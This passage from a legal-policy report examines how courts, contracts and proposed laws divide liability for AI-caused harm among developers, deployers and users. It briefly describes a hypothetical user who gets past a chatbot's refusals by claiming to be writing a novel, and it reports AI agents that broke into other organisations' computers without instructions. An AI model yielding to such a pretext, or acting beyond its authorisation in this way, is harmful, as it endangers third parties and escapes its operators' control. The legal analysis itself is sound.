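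The versions also differed in more than the user's intent. The AI system chose the crime in only one of them, and the developer behaved differently in each. An earlier experiment in the same paper partly separates these factors. The user's average blame was 49 when the AI system chose both the goal and the method, about the same as when the user set an innocent goal and the AI system chose the method. It was 87 when the user ordered the hack. The user's request therefore seems to matter more than the AI system's independence, though no version changed only the user's purpose while keeping the AI system's role the same.

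In Leib, Köbis and Soraperra's *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants could pay to punish real people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice from an AI system, advice from a human or no advice. They punished selfishness more harshly if the person had ignored advice to be generous, and more leniently if the advice had encouraged selfishness. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI system did not affect the punishment. If jurors reason in the same way, a refusal in the chat log will count against a user who went ahead, and encouragement from the chatbot will count in the user's favour. However, the study tested selfishness over small sums, and jurors may judge a serious harm such as a poisoning differently.

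No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given mock jurors a disputed chat log and varied what it showed about the user's intent. In the hacking study, participants read that the user was "malicious", which would be the point in dispute at a trial.

### What online stories leave out

Jurors in a trial hear witnesses whom the other side can cross-examine, and they may disbelieve them. In the Nguyen experiment, a one-line statement settled each disputed fact, such as that the fan "did not intend to assist a scam". The wording of such text can also affect the result. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* describes an experiment in which people read a story about dangerous health advice and assigned responsibility differently when only the wording changed, to present the AI system as an agent or as an instrument. In a trial, opposing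 lawyers would each choose the wording that suited their client.

Jurors also have to reach a verdict together. Somebody like P033 would have to defend giving the victim 15 extra points to other jurors, who might think the company should answer for its own product. Discussion could remove such shifts or spread them to the rest of the group, and individual answers cannot show which is more likely. A real jury would also not assign fault to the AI system first and then take it away. That step made the leakage visible, but it may also have suggested blaming the machine to some participants.

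The participants also differed from typical jurors. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 earlier Prolific studies. They spent a median of 48 minutes on the task, and 94 people dropped out. The pay was a flat $10, plus a possible bonus for persuasive explanations, and no real person gained or lost money because of their verdicts.

Some researchers now use language models as simulated jurors, which is cheaper but leaves out parts of a real trial. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026) tests such jurors on controversial criminal cases. Among its limitations, it lists that it merges stages of the trial, replaces testimony and cross-examination with a speech by the defendant, and has no group discussion leading to a unanimous verdict. Mock trials with groups of people would be a better test. Each group could hear the same injury case and read a chat log that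 differed only in the user's messages, then agree on what percentage of the blame each party bears.

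## Contract terms, statutes and proposals for dividing liability

Jurors divide fault after an injury, but companies try to divide it in advance, in the terms their users accept and in the contracts between developers and deployers. Some legislators have begun to override those contracts.

### What users agree to

For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues read the consumer terms of six services as they stood on 6 November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people separately read each set of terms using the same 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms resolved their disagreements. All six services made the user responsible for inputs and outputs and accepted no liability for either. They could all suspend or close an account over a forbidden output, but none explained how a user could control what the model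 produced.

Holding users responsible for what they type seems fair, but responsibility for the output is harder to defend, because the output also depends on the model and on hidden instructions. If the shop had such terms, a customer who asked an innocent question about a drain would be solely responsible for an answer that the shop had shaped by telling its chatbot to recommend products in pairs.

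The study covers the wording of the terms, which courts may not enforce. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The lodger never accepted the shop's terms, so they cannot reduce the lodger's claim. The terms may matter afterwards if they include an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the company for claims by other people. The company would then pay the lodger and bill the customer, which is pointless if the customer has no money.

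The terms may also be unenforceable against the customer. In the United States, a seller's disclaimer generally does not defeat a product liability claim for bodily injury from a new product. Courts also sometimes refuse to enforce waivers of negligence claims. In Tunkl v. Regents (1963), a hospital had required a patient to waive his right to sue before admitting him. California's Supreme Court held the waiver invalid because the public depends on hospitals and patients cannot bargain with them. A chatbot company would argue that people don't need chatbots the way they need hospitals. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, which weakens any defence based on terms that a teenager accepted.

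In the European Union, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues think several of the terms they read could fail this test, including DeepSeek's clause that only Chinese law applies. No court had ruled on the terms they studied, and they describe most of those terms as only potentially unfair.

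### Indemnities between companies

Developers and deployers also use indemnities. Suppose the shop has promised to cover any claim against the AI company, and a jury orders the AI company to pay the lodger $30,000. The lodger still collects from the AI company, which then recovers the money from the shop. The lodger loses nothing unless the AI company is insolvent, but the AI company has less reason to improve its model.

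In some contracts the AI provider indemnifies the customer instead, and a few of these indemnities depend on the customer's intent. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products if they left the built-in filters on and did not try to generate infringing material. Google made a similar promise a month later, with an exception for customers who set out to infringe. Under such a contract, a customer could lose this protection if its chat log showed many attempts to reproduce a famous cartoon, even though copyright law does not require intent.

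Two large corporations can bargain over such clauses, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but a shop that buys access to a model on standard terms has about as little bargaining power as a consumer.

### Colorado and California

A law that Colorado's governor approved on 14 May 2026 removes part of this bargaining. Its liability rules cover only claims of unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs or education, that an automated system materially influenced. They apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The court must assign the developer and deployer their relative shares of fault. The law does not create joint and several liability or change existing rules on it, and it gives victims no new right to sue.

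The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". For example, an employer might buy a tool that ranks job applicants and use it to choose whom to dismiss. If the developer never promoted that use, a dismissed worker could bring a discrimination claim under these rules only against the employer. A developer cannot avoid liability just by writing narrow instructions, because its advertisements count too.

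The law also voids any clause that makes one company pay for the other's own discrimination. A developer can still enforce an indemnity if the deployer used the system in an unapproved way and the developer met its own duties under the law. Misuse therefore depends on what the developer approved, which a court can determine from manuals and sales material without examining anyone's intent.

California's AB 316 rules out the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says that no defendant had yet succeeded with this defence. It cites a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that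 the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet feared that the bill would keep out all evidence about how the AI behaved. Before the bill passed, senators added a clause allowing evidence of causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The shop cannot argue that its chatbot invented the dangerous combination by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer or that the customer requested it. The lawyers will probably dispute foreseeability instead, using much of the same evidence.

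AB 316 also applies to users. A person whose AI agent sends a threat to a debtor cannot argue in defense that the agent chose the words. The statute does not mention intent or divide liability among the parties, so it has little effect on cases where the user plainly wanted the harm.

### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would make a developer strictly liable for an AI system that is unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Victims could also sue for careless design or missing warnings. Companies could not use their terms to waive these rights.

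Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and the misuse was the proximate cause of the harm. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates a system, including for personal use, so a customer who extracts a poison recipe would be a deployer and take on a developer's liability. The AI company would remain liable if the misuse was foreseeable.

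Two parts of the bill need better drafting. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place. Read literally, that could make an innocent person who used a bankrupt company's chatbot liable for the chatbot's defects. The bill also makes a developer and a deployer who both contributed "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the harm that each caused, which mixes two opposite rules. If the companies had 10% of the fault in the poisoning case, they would owe $10,000 of a $100,000 loss on one reading and all of it on the other.

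A similar Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would treat a deployer as a developer if it intentionally misused the product "contrary to the express warranty", so what counts as misuse would depend on what the developer had promised. A 2026 Senate proposal repeats the AI LEAD Act's rule on intentional misuse and adds a duty of care for chatbots, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

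After several AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). The existing federal hacking statute mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and there may be no such person if an agent breaks in without instructions. A criminal law for these cases needs some other kind of fault, and recklessness about what the agent might do seems the obvious candidate.

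Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help people in the lodger's position. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, it might override Colorado's and California's rules.

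| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | How it treats misuse or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 law | Applies from January 2027 | Developer not liable for uses it did not approve or promote |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Does not mention intent; keeps evidence of other people's fault |
| AI LEAD Act | Not passed | Developer liable despite foreseeable misuse; intentional misuser liable as a developer |
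| Illinois bill | Introduced | Intentional misuse contrary to the express warranty makes a deployer liable as a developer |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Introduced | Civil and criminal liability when agents hack |

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules and that some experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. Pending federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress and are preparing their own proposals on company liability (EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026)).

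### Hilbert's five layers

Each of these laws covers one part of the chain between the developer and the injury, while Hilbert offers a way to look at the whole chain. He argues that every machine learning system begins with a goal chosen by a person and that people make further choices at each later stage, so a court can trace any output back to human decisions. He sorts these decisions into five layers, numbered from zero.

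| Layer | Who decides | What they decide | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors and the AI developer | What the system learns to maximise | Reward for answers that people rate as helpful |
| 1. Training and alignment | The AI developer | Data, model design and human feedback | How much the model learned about dangerous mixtures |
| 2. Deployment | The deployer | Purpose, audience, hidden instructions and safeguards | An instruction to recommend products in pairs, with no safety check |
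| 3. User interaction | The user | Prompts, elicitation and misuse | The question about the drain, or about poison |
| 4. Duty of care after release | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Reading complaints; leaving the room when fumes appear |

At each layer, Hilbert asks three questions that courts already use. The first, attribution, is whether the party intended its conduct, and under what description. The shop meant to recommend two products but did not mean to make gas, so its act was intentional only when described as a recommendation. The second, causation, is whether the party's choice led to the harm and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. The third, apportionment, is what share of the liability the party should bear, which depends on the first two answers.

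In the accidental case, the customer asks how to clear a drain, and the answer to the attribution question is that nobody wanted gas. The causation question points mainly to layer 2, because the AI would probably not have suggested the mixture without the instruction to recommend pairs, and a shop that sells chemicals can foresee dangerous advice about them. The AI developer shares the fault if its model should have recognised the danger. The customer bears some fault for ignoring the labels on the bottles. If another customer had complained a month earlier and the shop had done nothing, layer 4 would add to the shop's share.

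The first three layers are the same in the deliberate case, in which the customer got past two refusals by claiming to be writing a novel, then poisoned a neighbour. On attribution, the customer ranks far above everyone else, because only the customer wanted this particular harm. On causation, the customer's instructions clearly dominated the output, but the safeguards may not have been reasonable if a one-line excuse got past them. If they were not, the company keeps a share of the liability.

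The layers help identify people other than the user and the AI who may be responsible. In Hilbert's example, a chatbot does not connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a school's map and nearby gun shops. He puts much of the responsibility on whoever designed the chat service without memory between messages, and less on the developer of the underlying model.

### A careless company and a malicious user

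Hilbert's central claim is that the more specific a party's intent about an output, the more responsible the party is for it. The same badly guarded chatbot could lead to two different injuries. In one, a child asks an innocent question and receives a recipe for poisonous gas. In the other, a poisoner asks for the recipe and uses it. The company made the same choices and had the same general intent in both cases. If a court simply ranks the parties by how specific their intent was, the company might bear 90% of the fault in the first case and 10% in the second. On a $100,000 loss, it would pay $80,000 less in the second case because the user was malicious, even though it was equally careless in both.

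The ranking is still correct about blame, since the poisoner is worse than the company, but it should not directly set each party's share of the damages. Hilbert partly avoids this mistake by accepting joint and several liability when nobody can separate the parties' contributions to the harm. But if the victim can then collect everything from the company, the party with the least specific intent may pay the whole award. The joint liability rule determines what the victim gets, and specificity of intent then determines who should reimburse whom.

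Another problem with tracing harm to human choices is that people make choices about every product, including the shape of a kitchen knife. Tracing those choices shows that a person was involved but not that the person did anything wrong, so a court still needs a standard of care or a definition of a defect. The article discloses that Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and its optimism about existing law may partly reflect the cases that brought companies to court.

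Mukherjee and Chang argue that when a person and an agent work together, separating their contributions is often impossible in practice, because each responds to what the other did. This objection is strong in copyright, where protection depends on which parts a human wrote, but weaker in an injury case with a full log, which will usually show who first mentioned poison. Hilbert points out that the law has never needed exact shares. A US programme compensates workers exposed to radiation once the exposure is judged as likely as not to have caused their illness.

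### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists of law often treat liability as a way to prevent harm rather than to assign blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost.

Suppose the shop's chatbot injures ten customers a year, at $100,000 each. A check on chemical pairs would cost the shop $50,000 a year and prevent nine injuries. If all 200,000 customers read both labels, it would cost them $200,000 in time, a dollar each, and prevent five. Retraining the model would cost the AI company $2 million a year and prevent nine. The shop can therefore prevent injuries at the lowest cost. But if 1,000 similar shops use the same model, retraining costs only $2,000 per shop, and the AI company can prevent them at the lowest cost. A court that looks at one accident could easily miss that retraining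 protects customers at all the shops.

The argument also applies to indemnities. If the two companies can bargain freely, they will shift the risk to whichever can reduce it more cheaply, and a law that cancels their agreement could do harm. If the shop had to accept the AI company's standard terms, the indemnity only reflects which company had more bargaining power.

A malicious user can avoid the harm more easily than anyone else, but liability does little to deter someone already willing to commit a serious crime. The Institute for Law & AI argues that developers and some deployers have the most control over whether criminals get hold of powerful systems. Yet they may escape liability because courts can treat a criminal's act as breaking the chain of causation, which leaves the victim with a claim only against the criminal.

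That claim may be worthless. A user with $5,000 who has a 50% chance of being caught expects to pay $2,500 for causing a $100,000 loss. Proving malice can reduce what the victim recovers, because a careless customer's home insurance might pay the lodger, but insurers generally do not cover deliberate harm. If the user cannot be found, as with the scammer in the fake kidnapping story, some states still let the jury assign that person a share of the fault. Under several liability, the victim cannot collect that share.

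Suppose a better filter would cost a company $1 million a year, including the annoyance to honest users it blocks, and would prevent 20 poisonings at $100,000 each. The company should install it, because it would prevent $2 million in harm. If juries assign the company 10% of the fault and liability is several, installing the filter saves it only $200,000 in damages, so it has no financial reason to do so. If the company must cover the whole loss because the poisoners have no money, the filter saves it $2 million and it will install it.

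This does not justify making companies pay for everything. A company could identify more users by demanding a passport from each one, but millions of honest people would lose their privacy, and that loss counts against the precaution. The developer of a downloadable model cannot supervise anyone after release, so its only easy precautions are in how it trains the model and whether it releases it.

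### Strict liability

In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill that would make developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, strictly liable for all catastrophic harm they cause. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Frontier developers that contributed to the same harm would be jointly and severally liable. The bill would exempt deployers and end users from this liability, though a malicious user would presumably still face ordinary lawsuits and prosecution. A developer that releases a model for download would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

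Under this bill, a terrorist's intent would not change what the developer owes. Critics can object that a careful company would be paying for crimes it could not sensibly have prevented. If the filter in the last example cost $3 million a year instead of $1 million, a strictly liable company would not install it, because paying $2 million in claims would be cheaper. The company would take the same precautions as under a negligence rule, but it would also have to pay the claims.

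The reply is that somebody bears the $2 million in either case, and under negligence it is the victims. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues more generally that the risk should move from society to the companies seeking the revenue. A company that pays for all the harm will also think harder about whether to release a model at all, a decision that courts rarely examine in negligence cases. Strict liability therefore changes how much of a risky activity takes place as well as how carefully companies do it. This is a good reply for catastrophes, but a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer, so strict liability needs compulsory insurance or a shared fund, like the one American nuclear operators pay into.

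The Future of Life Institute (2026) also drafted a milder bill based on product liability. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, and it would cancel business contracts that shift the developer's liability to others. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective.

### Negligence with a reversed burden of proof

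The main difficulty with ordinary negligence is proof, because an injured customer cannot see the training data or the test results. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard for AI programs removes the need to prove intent, but the customer still cannot see this evidence.

Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records needed to meet it.

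Companies can object that a presumption encourages weak claims, including from users who coaxed out the harmful answer and then sued. They might settle those claims or make their chatbots refuse more. But companies could usually use the chat log in their rebuttal. It would help rebut the presumption if it showed elaborate efforts to get around the chatbot's safeguards, but not if it showed an innocent question about a drain. Of the proposals here, this one gives evidence of the user's conduct the clearest role, because that evidence helps determine whether the design was adequate without automatically excusing the company.

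### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets conditions fixed in advance. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors, if the developer publishes specified information about the model. It would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Supporters want to give small companies certainty and all companies a reason to disclose more.

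A company that meets the conditions may do nothing more to prevent harm. Rules written in one year may not cover a weakness that users discover the next, and the injured person would then bear the loss. Legislators could end the protection once the company learns of a specific danger, or treat compliance only as evidence of care. The AI LEAD Act takes the second approach to safety regulations, so a court may consider compliance but may still find a defect.

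Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares approaches to liability for AI agents and calls for more work on combining them. For example, a compensation fund could pay victims when a safe harbour makes a compliant company immune. Hilbert's model for the fund is the American vaccine injury compensation programme, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not found that the vaccine caused the injury.

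A fund for AI injuries would compensate a third party, such as a poisoned neighbour, without a trial over the company's safeguards. It would also reduce companies' incentive to improve those safeguards, unless each company's contribution rose with the number of claims against it. The fund's administrators would still have to judge intent, but only when the injured person was the user who had asked for the harmful answer.
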